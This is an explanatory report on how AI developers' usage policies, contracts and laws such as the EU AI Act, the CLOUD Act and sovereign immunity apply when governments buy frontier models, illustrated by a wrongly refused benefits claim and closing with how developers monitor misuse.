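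The labour ministry's assistant is close to the boundary of Anthropic's exemption for general information, which covers explaining a rule without applying it to somebody's circumstances. Its summary of an outdated page about partial benefit was probably exempt. If it had recommended refusing this particular claim, the caseworker would have put the ministry in breach of the policy by passing the recommendation on without checking it.

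The same distinction would matter for Rwanda's health projects, where ranking patients on a treatment waiting list would be a high-risk use that needs a qualified reviewer.

The claimant cannot enforce any of this, because the requirement to tell her about the AI is in a contract she is not a party to. If the ministry ignores it, only a company further up the chain can object. The developer is unlikely to find out, because the requests sent to the model don't show whether the ministry's letter mentioned the AI. Her own country's law may give her a right to be told, which would be much more useful to her.

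### Exceptions for governments

A particular agency may be subject to different rules from the published ones. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. To do so, it must judge that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate to limit the harms the usage policy is meant to prevent. A contract term that changes the usage policy for one government customer is a government exception.

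Anthropic has made such exceptions since 2024, when it announced the first ones for "carefully selected government agencies". These allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to uncover human trafficking, detect covert influence campaigns or give warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations for these agencies. It also limited the exceptions to models in a lower-risk category under its safety framework.

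According to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a news report reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the criteria in Anthropic's terms at the time included "the extent of the agency's willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue". This is sensible if the developer cannot see what the agency does with the model, since conversation may be its main source of information, but it is very hard for an outsider to check.

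The present clause is broader than the 2024 announcement. It does not mention intelligence analysis, and it does not list any restrictions that exceptions cannot relax. Anthropic may well still refuse to relax its weapons rules for most governments, but the clause would allow it to relax them for any government whose safeguards it considered adequate.

Nothing in the clause limits it to the United States either, but no foreign agency is publicly known to have an exception. The national security products Anthropic has announced are for Americans. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models available only to people working in classified American settings. The foreign deployments Anthropic has announced, in Britain, Iceland and Rwanda, are civilian and would not obviously need an exception. These facts are weak evidence that no foreign exception exists, because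 neither party has to disclose one and an intelligence agency would have good reasons not to.

An undisclosed exception makes it harder to hold a state buyer to the rules. A journalist who discovers that a foreign army uses Claude to analyse intercepted messages could read the usage policy and conclude that this is a violation. But the army's contract with Anthropic may permit it, and only people who have seen the contract would know.

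### OpenAI's principles for national security

In July 2026, OpenAI set out its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which it uses to decide which security and police work to support. The principles are company policy, so they bind a government only as far as OpenAI writes them into a contract.

OpenAI gives priority to governments that will use its models lawfully, accountably and for the benefit of their people. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, but being an ally "is not enough on its own". Any partner, American or foreign, is supposed to stay within the same limits. OpenAI will not support:

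- mass surveillance by a government of its own population or of others in its territory;
- systems that decide, or automatically trigger decisions, about identifiable people's rights, liberty, safety or access to essential services, without appropriate human judgment;
- the use of force without appropriate human judgment;
- attempts to evade the law, elections, audits or other oversight, including any use that facilitates war crimes or other gross violations of human rights.

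Much depends on what "appropriate" means. OpenAI says humans need not approve every action a weapon takes, as long as they make informed decisions about what kind of target it may engage, for how long, where and under what constraints. It gives targeting systems extra scrutiny but does not rule them out. It also declines to distinguish between offensive and defensive operations, arguing that the same operation can be described as either. The terms of its cyber-defence programme are much stricter and forbid offensive operations altogether. An allied government could therefore have one OpenAI contract that bans attacks and another that allows some.

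If a partner's conduct is persistently inconsistent with the principles, OpenAI may "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership". To do this, it has to know what the partner is doing, and it concedes that in highly sensitive settings "our visibility may appropriately be limited". It therefore relies on the government's own overseers. In high-risk deployments, officials with enough authority, expertise and access should have a way to monitor use, and OpenAI may add audit logs or misuse classifiers. If no suitable party can meaningfully oversee a system, OpenAI says it should not deploy it.

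OpenAI compares its process to common law, with each decision about a proposed use becoming a precedent for later ones. But it promises to share these precedents "with the company", whereas common-law courts publish their judgments. OpenAI says it will communicate changes to the principles, but a foreign parliament that wanted to know how it had ruled on a similar case would have to ask, with no assurance of an answer.

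### An ally without elections

The principles are easiest to apply to a country like Canada. OpenAI acknowledges that some important American allies or partners do not fit a framework based on democracy, and those countries are a better test of the principles.

A hypothetical monarchy hosts an American air base. It has courts but no elected parliament, and insulting the ruler is a crime. Its air force wants a model to help plan radar maintenance, and its interior ministry wants one to read social media and flag extremists.

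For both requests, OpenAI must first decide whether the monarchy is eligible. Strategic alignment may count in the monarchy's favour, but it "should not decide the question by itself". OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight, the strength of the country's laws and the risks of the particular deployment. It gives these factors no weights and sets no minimum score. The monarchy does badly on democracy, but the principles don't disqualify it for that. Radar maintenance carries little risk to the population, so OpenAI could probably approve that request under a reasonable reading of the principles.

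The interior ministry's request is harder because some of the limits depend on local law. OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, but a royal decree can authorise almost anything. The company also opposes retaliation against people for the lawful exercise of their rights, but criticising the ruler is illegal in this country. However, monitoring under a decree that sets no real constraints would still be "unconstrained", and the ban on facilitating gross human rights violations applies whatever local law permits.

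OpenAI's requirement for meaningful overseers ought to settle the matter. The officials who would supervise the interior ministry answer to the same ruler as the ministry does, so it is difficult to see how they could meet that requirement. On a fair reading, OpenAI should refuse the request, though on a generous one it could accept a new inspector's office as enough oversight and go ahead. The principles even allow for "carefully structured engagement" to help agencies develop better safeguards, which someone who wanted the sale could cite to justify it.

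OpenAI defers to its partners on choices about force and privacy because it accepts that those choices belong to governments "accountable to their publics". That reason does not apply to the monarchy, so OpenAI has to judge for itself whether the surveillance is acceptable. But it also holds that it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". The company would therefore have to exercise the most judgment in undemocratic countries, where it has the least help. The simplest solution would be to refuse all security work for undemocratic governments, but OpenAI has chosen not to.

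OpenAI plans to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, which is a federation of hereditary monarchies and an American partner. OpenAI does not name the UAE, or any other country, as an example of this category.

### Two opposite contracts

The clearest example of a developer keeping control over a military customer is OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon for use in classified systems, described in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract.

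The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", which seems to set no limit. OpenAI relies on three other measures to constrain that use. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on devices in the field, so its own safeguards, including classifiers it can update, stay between the user and the model. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers work with the department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can also end the contract if the department violates it.

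The contract's wording is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI describes one of its red lines as no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract extract bars the model from independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these required human control in some situation, the clause would not prohibit the use. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The extract gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for phrases such as "applicable law".

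OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deal excludes. This argument works for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for a system that chooses targets in a data centre and sends the coordinates to a drone. The July principles, which OpenAI calls an evolution in its approach, are even looser than this red line because they allow weapons to act within limits that humans have set in advance.

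Three days after reaching the agreement, the parties strengthened its surveillance terms. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from brokers. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

A foreign defence ministry could not copy OpenAI's Pentagon contract unchanged. Its own citizens would need the protection that the text gives Americans, and every American statute in it would need a local equivalent, which some countries lack. Many of the features that reassure OpenAI would also look like foreign surveillance to the ministry. It might object to having an American company's staff inside its classified systems, particularly if their clearances came from Washington.

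In 2021, Israel signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon. The contract reportedly bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access to their services, even if Israel's use breaches their terms of service. The Guardian reported this in October 2025 from leaked documents, working with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. If the report is correct, a company that enforced its usage policy by cutting Israel off would be breaking the contract. Microsoft, which has no part in Nimbus, did withdraw some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025.

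Google and Amazon both denied evading their legal obligations. Their denial mostly concerns a different allegation in the same report, that they had agreed to alert Israel in code if a foreign court secretly ordered them to hand over its data. On the usage rules, Google says that Israeli ministries on its commercial cloud "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". It has also said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

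These accounts may be compatible. A ministry can promise in one document to follow the rules while another bars the company from suspending the ministry for breaking them. Google's terms would then apply, as Google says, but it could do little to enforce them, as The Guardian says. The full contract would settle this, but it is not public.

Nimbus suggests that a determined state buyer can get such a clause from two of the largest technology companies. But it is a contract for general cloud services that predates today's frontier models, so it doesn't show that any AI developer has accepted one for its models. If a developer's model runs on a cloud with similar terms, the developer may keep all the rights in its usage policy but find that the cloud provider has promised not to help enforce them.

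### What happened when the Pentagon refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a government rejecting a supplier's limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, and later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, found from emails released in court that the two sides were arguing about these guardrails and not about access as such. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in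 *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. It restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal designations. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them unlawful and, in the words of Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, "called it retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

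The majority's reasoning worries other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. The association represents firms that sell to governments, so its alarm is predictable. But the concern is reasonable, because companies will be more hesitant to insist on usage restrictions if doing so can get them treated as a security risk.

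A foreign government could not use this American procedure, though it could exclude a developer from its own purchasing. For most countries that would be a mild threat, because the developer would lose one customer, perhaps a small one, while the ministry would lose one of very few suppliers of frontier models. The Pentagon could do more damage because the designation would restrict the use of Claude on Pentagon projects by the many companies that work for it, presumably including foreign ones. The US government is therefore the one most able to punish Anthropic for its limits. If pressure makes Anthropic relax its rules at home, that could eventually affect what it asks of customers abroad.

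### Should a company limit an elected government?

The Pentagon has a serious argument for demanding "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI makes a version of it in its own principles: accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Voters can remove a defence minister but not the chief executive of an AI company. If a parliament has debated a form of surveillance and passed a law to permit and constrain it, a company that still forbids it is overruling people with a much better claim to decide.

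The argument is stronger when the buyer is foreign. Unlike Americans, Japanese and Polish voters do not elect the Congress that can regulate Anthropic and OpenAI, yet those companies' rules may determine what Japanese and Polish ministries can do. The rules may also reflect American worries, and some could seem strange to a country with a long tradition of identity cards and population registers.

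The usual reply is that a supplier may choose what it sells. If a developer refuses to help with facial recognition, a ministry keeps every power it had before it bought the model, and it can look for another supplier, build its own system or run an open-weight model. If the developer shares responsibility for what its customers do, as Thompson's test implies, it would be odd to deny the developer any right to refuse.

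*Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026), a commentary in the Deccan Chronicle, presents a company's limits on government use as partly protecting democracy. Anthropic's proposed terms would have kept a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions that leads to a lethal strike. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that replaced them with software would no longer face that risk. But a legislature could require a human in the chain just as well as a company could, so the argument supports company limits mainly where the legislature has not acted.

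In many countries, a use of AI is lawful only because nobody has yet passed a law about it. A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" then lets the executive use the model for anything parliament has not yet forbidden, and it is hard to argue that a company that objects is defying the voters. Where the law is detailed and the courts are independent, a developer has much less reason to add its own rules. The monarchy with the air base has no democratic authority, so it cannot appeal to that authority when a developer objects.

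The reply about free choice also has a weakness, because it holds only if the ministry can go elsewhere. It usually can before signing. Two years later, when its software, training and procedures all depend on one model, switching may take months, and a new restriction from the developer works more like a veto than a condition of sale. So the timing of a restriction matters a great deal. A ministry that reads the usage policy and signs has accepted the restrictions in it, but not really those the developer adds later with 30 days' notice.

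Anthropic's terms for US federal agencies mostly solve this problem by freezing the usage policy until the current order ends. The developer can still decide what to sell in the next order, and the agency knows the rules for the period it has paid for. A foreign ministry needs that clause at least as much, and the developer would lose very little by offering it.

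## Whose law reaches the developer, the state buyer and the users?

The claimant whose benefit the labour ministry wrongly refused has no contract to rely on, but legislation can still give her rights and impose duties on companies that have no direct dealings with her. However, several countries' laws apply to the same supply chain at once, and most of them make exceptions for national security.

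The buyer's own law matters most, because a ministry cannot contract out of it. The most detailed example is the 2024 AI Act, which the EU amended substantially in July 2026.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system "under its authority" for anything other than private purposes. Both definitions explicitly include public authorities. They appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text.

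The Act distinguishes a model from a system built on it, so one assistant can have two providers. The foreign developer is the provider of the model. If the integrator sells the assistant under its own brand, the integrator is the provider of the system and the ministry is only a deployer. If the ministry commissions the assistant and launches it under its own name, the ministry is both the provider and the deployer of the system. The Act does not define a separate role for the host.

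This matters most for high-risk systems, which are subject to the heaviest duties. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, selecting job applicants and grading students. A system with a listed use does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider first decides whether this exception applies and must register the system, but a national authority can overrule the provider's decision.

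Under Article 25, a party also becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A ministry could easily change a system's purpose by accident. If it gave caseworkers ordinary ChatGPT accounts and told them to assess eligibility with them, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to test and document a product it did not build and cannot inspect.

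In that situation, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Anthropic would find it hard to claim this exemption for benefit decisions, because its usage policy allows them if a qualified person reviews them. A developer that banned such decisions would owe the ministry no help, so the Act gives developers a slight incentive to write broad prohibitions that they may never enforce.

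When someone else builds a developer's model into a high-risk system, a related rule requires the developer and the system's provider to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking either rule. The rules at least give the provider a legal right to be told about the model's known weaknesses.

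### What the ministry has to do

Articles 26 and 27 contain the main duties of a public authority that deploys a high-risk system. It must:

- assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, including who could be harmed and how they can complain, and send the results to the national authority;
- register its use of the system in an EU database;
- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
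- make sure that the input data is relevant, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it seems to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the national authority;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes or assists in decisions about them.

Deployers' duty to keep logs covers only those "under their control". The integrator holds the labour ministry's logs, so the ministry could meet this duty without holding any. Providers must also keep the logs they control, which helps, but the ministry would still be wise to secure access to them in its contract.

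A "serious incident" includes deaths, damage to infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A system that wrongly refused benefits to people of one nationality could therefore count, even if nobody was physically hurt.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. They can order a provider to fix a system or have it taken off the market, but each country decides whether and how much they can fine public bodies. A ministry could therefore pay nothing for a breach that would bring a company a fine of millions of euros. By contrast, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU institutions it oversees up to €750,000 for most breaches. Those institutions include agencies such as ENISA, which uses OpenAI's cyber models.

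### What the developer has to do, and who can make it

The developer's duties depend on the model, not on what a ministry does with it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to keep technical documentation for regulators, give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

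Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk, and every frontier model almost certainly exceeds that threshold. The developer must test such a model adversarially, assess and reduce its Union-wide risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer that publishes a model's parameters is exempt from some Article 53 duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

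The European Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself and request access to source code. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No ministry has comparable power over a foreign developer, so an EU member state that is unhappy with a model has good reason to involve the Commission.

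The July amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose model and software come from the same company. ChatGPT is one, so in Malta the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, rather than a Maltese regulator. National authorities remain responsible for systems that an integrator builds on someone else's model, and for nearly all deployers. Maltese residents with free subscriptions are not deployers if they use ChatGPT privately. The government may not be one either, since it hands out the subscriptions without using ChatGPT under its own authority. National authorities must also assist the AI Office whenever it needs access to a public authority's data.

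### Rules that have not started yet

Much of this does not apply yet. The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules for benefits from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model developers; duty to tell people they are talking to an AI |
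| 2 August 2027 | Duties of developers for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems that public authorities use |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

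As the last row of the table shows, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already in service before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, but a public authority must comply by August 2030 in any case. A ministry that launched a benefits assistant today could avoid the rules for more than three and a half years. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Replacement probably should count, because the new model may answer the same question differently. Few assistants would then keep the exemption for long, but ministries would have a reason to stay on an old model.

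Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, if the decision relied on a high-risk system. Probably nobody can use this right yet, because although Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, the article that defines high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027.

### Soldiers, spies and the word "exclusively"

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it covers an army's private contractor as well as the army itself. The Act also does not change member states' powers over national security.

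Police forces get no such exclusion. Many of their uses are high-risk, although they can keep some information out of the public database. An interior ministry therefore has an incentive to describe a surveillance tool as national security rather than policing. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

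The word "exclusively" also limits the exclusion, so the Act applies to a system that a defence ministry shares with a civilian agency. Other cases are harder, such as an army using a model to screen applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, but the army would presumably argue that finding soldiers is a defence purpose.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so a developer that sells the same model to a European army and to ordinary European businesses still owes the Commission its documentation and risk assessments. The Act does not cover what the army does with the model.

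### Britain and Rwanda

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. A British ministry is bound mainly by administrative law, which courts enforce through judicial review, and by data protection law.

Administrative law is vaguer but can still be strict. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a police force's use of facial recognition software in public. Equality law required the force to consider whether the software might discriminate. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, which had never tried to check for bias itself. The duty belonged to the public authority, which could not delegate it. The same reasoning ought to apply to a ministry that buys a frontier model, even if the developer keeps its training data secret.

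British data protection law, like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. The ministry is normally the controller, and the integrator and host are processors. The developer may be neither if it never receives the data, as seems to be the case when Claude runs on Amazon's Bedrock. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's restrictions on fully automated decisions, but people must still be able to contest such decisions and have a human intervene. To protect national security, a minister can sign a certificate exempting data from much of this law, and a person directly affected can challenge the certificate before a tribunal.

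British law requires less paperwork before a launch than the EU's AI Act will, but courts can already apply it to decisions made today, whereas the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply.

Rwanda has a national AI policy but does not appear to have a binding AI statute. Its main relevant law is a 2021 data protection act, which resembles the GDPR in many ways and restricts purely automated decisions. The act also requires organisations to store personal data inside Rwanda unless they hold a certificate permitting storage abroad. If teachers with Claude Pro subscriptions enter details about their pupils, that data presumably leaves the country, so some organisation should hold a certificate, but neither Anthropic nor the government has said which one does.

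The National Cyber Security Authority enforces the act. It also protects the state's networks, so it may not be the best judge of a complaint about a government security project. The health projects are a greater concern, because no Rwandan law seems to require the kind of rights assessment or public registration that an EU health ministry will eventually have to complete.

### American law abroad

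Some US legal duties apply to American developers wherever they sell. They may not deal with people under US sanctions, export controlled technology without a licence, or bribe foreign officials to win a contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims made to foreign customers if important parts of the conduct happened in the United States.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, regardless of where their customers are. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so wrong advice about unemployment benefit in another country falls far below the threshold.

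None of these laws requires a developer to check how a foreign ministry treats its country's citizens. The American government's rules on its own use of AI bind only American agencies. A developer's home law protects the home country's interests, and foreigners benefit when they share those interests.

Home law can also weaken a foreign ministry's control over its data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 arose from a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to comply with an American warrant for the emails, and an appeals court sided with the company. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A communications or cloud company under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

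Suppose the labour ministry's assistant runs in the country's own capital, on machines owned by an American cloud company. An American prosecutor investigating fraud could get a warrant for stored requests, even though the machines are abroad. The company could object that disclosure would break local law, but the CLOUD Act provides an explicit procedure for this objection only if the country has an agreement with Washington under the act, as Britain and Australia do. Elsewhere, the company has to rely on judges' general willingness to respect foreign law. In the EU, the GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's order to transfer data unless an international agreement supports it, so the company may have to break either American or EU law.

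Under the CLOUD Act, American prosecutors must be investigating a crime and need a warrant from a judge to read stored content, so the Act does not give Washington free access to everything on American clouds, as people sometimes claim. The company can only hand over what it has. Under zero data retention there may be nothing to disclose, and in an air-gapped deployment the data never reaches the company. But with a warrant, prosecutors could obtain the 30-day copies that AWS normally keeps for some Claude models. In 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee French public data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

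A foreign ministry should probably worry more about intelligence gathering. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has renewed several times, has allowed American agencies to compel communications companies to help them monitor foreigners abroad. It requires no individual warrant or suspicion of a crime, and foreign governments are an obvious target.

### Treaties and principles

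The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU are among those that have signed, but signatories must ratify the treaty before its duties bind them.

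The convention covers public authorities and "private actors acting on their behalf", which would include the labour ministry's integrator. For other companies, each country may either apply the convention's principles directly or take other measures to achieve the same aims. Any obligation on a developer in California would therefore be indirect and depend on what a country chose to do. States must assess AI's risks to human rights, document systems well enough for people to contest decisions, and give those people an effective way to complain. A conference of member states reviews progress, but the convention creates no court.

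The AI convention has wide security exemptions. A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. In Council of Europe countries, though, the older European Convention on Human Rights still applies to intelligence agencies, and people can take a case to the court in Strasbourg once they have exhausted the courts at home. This is much more useful than the AI convention to someone wronged by a security service.

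The United Nations has no comparable AI treaty. Its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask companies to avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses. Companies should also try to prevent abuses "directly linked" to their products through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to them. For example, if a foreign police force used a developer's model to track dissidents, the developer should use whatever leverage it had to stop this and, if that failed, consider ending the relationship. The principles also ask states to promote respect for human rights among the companies they buy from, so the ministry has a responsibility too.

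Although the principles have no national security exemption, they do not bind companies and explicitly create no new obligations in international law, so nobody can sue a developer for ignoring them. An EU directive turns part of them into law for very large companies, but it mostly covers suppliers and distribution, not what a customer does with the product.

### Who can sue whom?

A state is generally immune from lawsuits in another country's courts. Most countries now make an exception for commercial activity, so that companies can safely do business with governments. The US exception is in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976.

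If a foreign ministry stops paying its developer, its immunity from suit in US courts depends partly on whether the purchase was commercial. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that this turns on the nature of the act, not its purpose. A state acts commercially when it does something a private party could do, such as contracting to buy army boots or even bullets. Buying access to a model is commercial under that test, even if the buyer is an army. A contract clause that waives immunity or agrees to arbitration further strengthens the developer's position.

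A developer that wins a lawsuit against a state may still not collect any money, because the state's property has its own protection, which is stronger than the state's protection from being sued. A creditor can usually seize only commercial assets, not embassies or military equipment. In 2012 an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release. A developer with an unpaid bill would surely rather suspend the account than sue.

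The developer has no immunity, so a ministry can sue it. If the ministry sues in an American court, however, it loses its own immunity from related counterclaims.

An affected person can sue her own ministry in her own country's courts, where foreign-state immunity does not apply. A suit against it in California would fail because, although the ministry's purchase of the model was commercial, her complaint would concern the refusal of a benefit, which only a state can do. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993). A Saudi hospital had recruited an American employee in the United States, and he said that Saudi police later jailed and tortured him. The court held that Saudi Arabia was immune because his claim concerned police power rather than his job.

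A person affected by a government's use of a model could try to sue the developer, which does not share its customer's immunity. When WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, NSO argued that it was protected because its customers were governments. An American appeals court rejected this argument in 2021. The person's main difficulty is finding a law that the developer broke. She has no contract with the developer, and without one, courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. The Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners sue in American courts for serious violations of international law, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed it. In 2021 the Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States were not enough to support a claim about abuses abroad.

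The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make it easier to claim against its manufacturer. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a lost benefit payment.

### The claimant, inside the EU and outside it

In this example, the labour ministry is in an EU member state and launched the assistant this year under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. In December 2026 the assistant summarises the outdated page, and the caseworker refuses the claim.

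The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and the ministry might argue that they never will, because the assistant only explains guidance. Whether that argument holds depends partly on the ministry's own documents. Under the Act, a system's purpose depends on its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation, so a training slide that told caseworkers to settle claims with the assistant would weaken the argument. If the rules did apply, the duty to ensure relevant input data would fit this mistake fairly well, since last month's earnings limit is hardly relevant to this month's claim. The ministry would reply that the integrator controlled the index, but that reply is weak because the ministry had accepted the monthly schedule.

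The GDPR already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and a caseworker's signature may not be enough to avoid this restriction. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A court could treat the assistant's answers in the same way if the ministry's caseworkers nearly always followed them, though a single forgotten click would not prove that they did.

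The claimant could also ask the ministry for all the data it holds about her. But to protect privacy, the integrator's software rejects questions with identifying details, so the log probably contains a question about an unnamed person with two part-time jobs. The ministry might honestly answer that it has no record of any AI output about her.

The claimant's best remedy is an ordinary appeal. The caseworker applied the wrong earnings limit, and a tribunal can reverse the decision without anyone mentioning AI. But she must realise that the figure was wrong before the appeal deadline. The tribunal will not fix the index, so the next claimant may get the same wrong answer.

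If the ministry were instead in a non-EU country that has a basic data protection law but has not ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it would not have to register the assistant or assess its effect on rights. The developer would still write its documentation for EU regulators, and if the Commission made the developer improve the model, the ministry's users would probably benefit too. But neither the ministry nor its integrator could demand that documentation under EU law, and a Commission recall would cover only the EU market.

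One exception is that the AI Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if somebody uses their system's output inside it. If the claimant moved to Lisbon and the ministry sent its refusal there, she could argue that the Act covers her case once its high-risk rules begin. Regulators would have trouble enforcing the Act against a foreign ministry, which could claim immunity for a decision about benefits.

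Otherwise she depends on her own country's appeals system. If that system works, she is about as well off as the European claimant is today. If it doesn't, American law is unlikely to help her, because the developer's model accurately summarised the page it received, and even a sympathetic judge in San Francisco would struggle to find the developer at fault.

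## Who can see misuse while it is happening?

The claimant can appeal only after the ministry has refused her claim. Developers and cloud companies try to detect misuse while it is happening, but they designed their monitoring mainly for businesses. How much misuse they can detect in a foreign ministry depends on who stores the text of the requests and who may read it.

### From a logged request to a closed account

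If OpenAI hosts the model, it logs the requests of a caseworker who pastes claimants' social media posts into the assistant to look for undeclared work. When a customer's software uses OpenAI's models, the company by default keeps requests, answers and its classifiers' results for up to 30 days, or longer to comply with the law or prevent harm.

A misuse classifier also scans the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes several designs. A developer can ask a language model whether a text is harmful, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at high volume. It can also train a model specifically for the job, and that model can stop a harmful answer while the main model is still writing it. A probe is cheaper and looks for warning patterns in the main model's internal calculations, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version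 of the main model.

People then review some of the flagged text. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud and does not show OpenAI the requests. Its AI systems review a sample of suspicious traffic before any human does. Human reviewers can open only text that was flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval each time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

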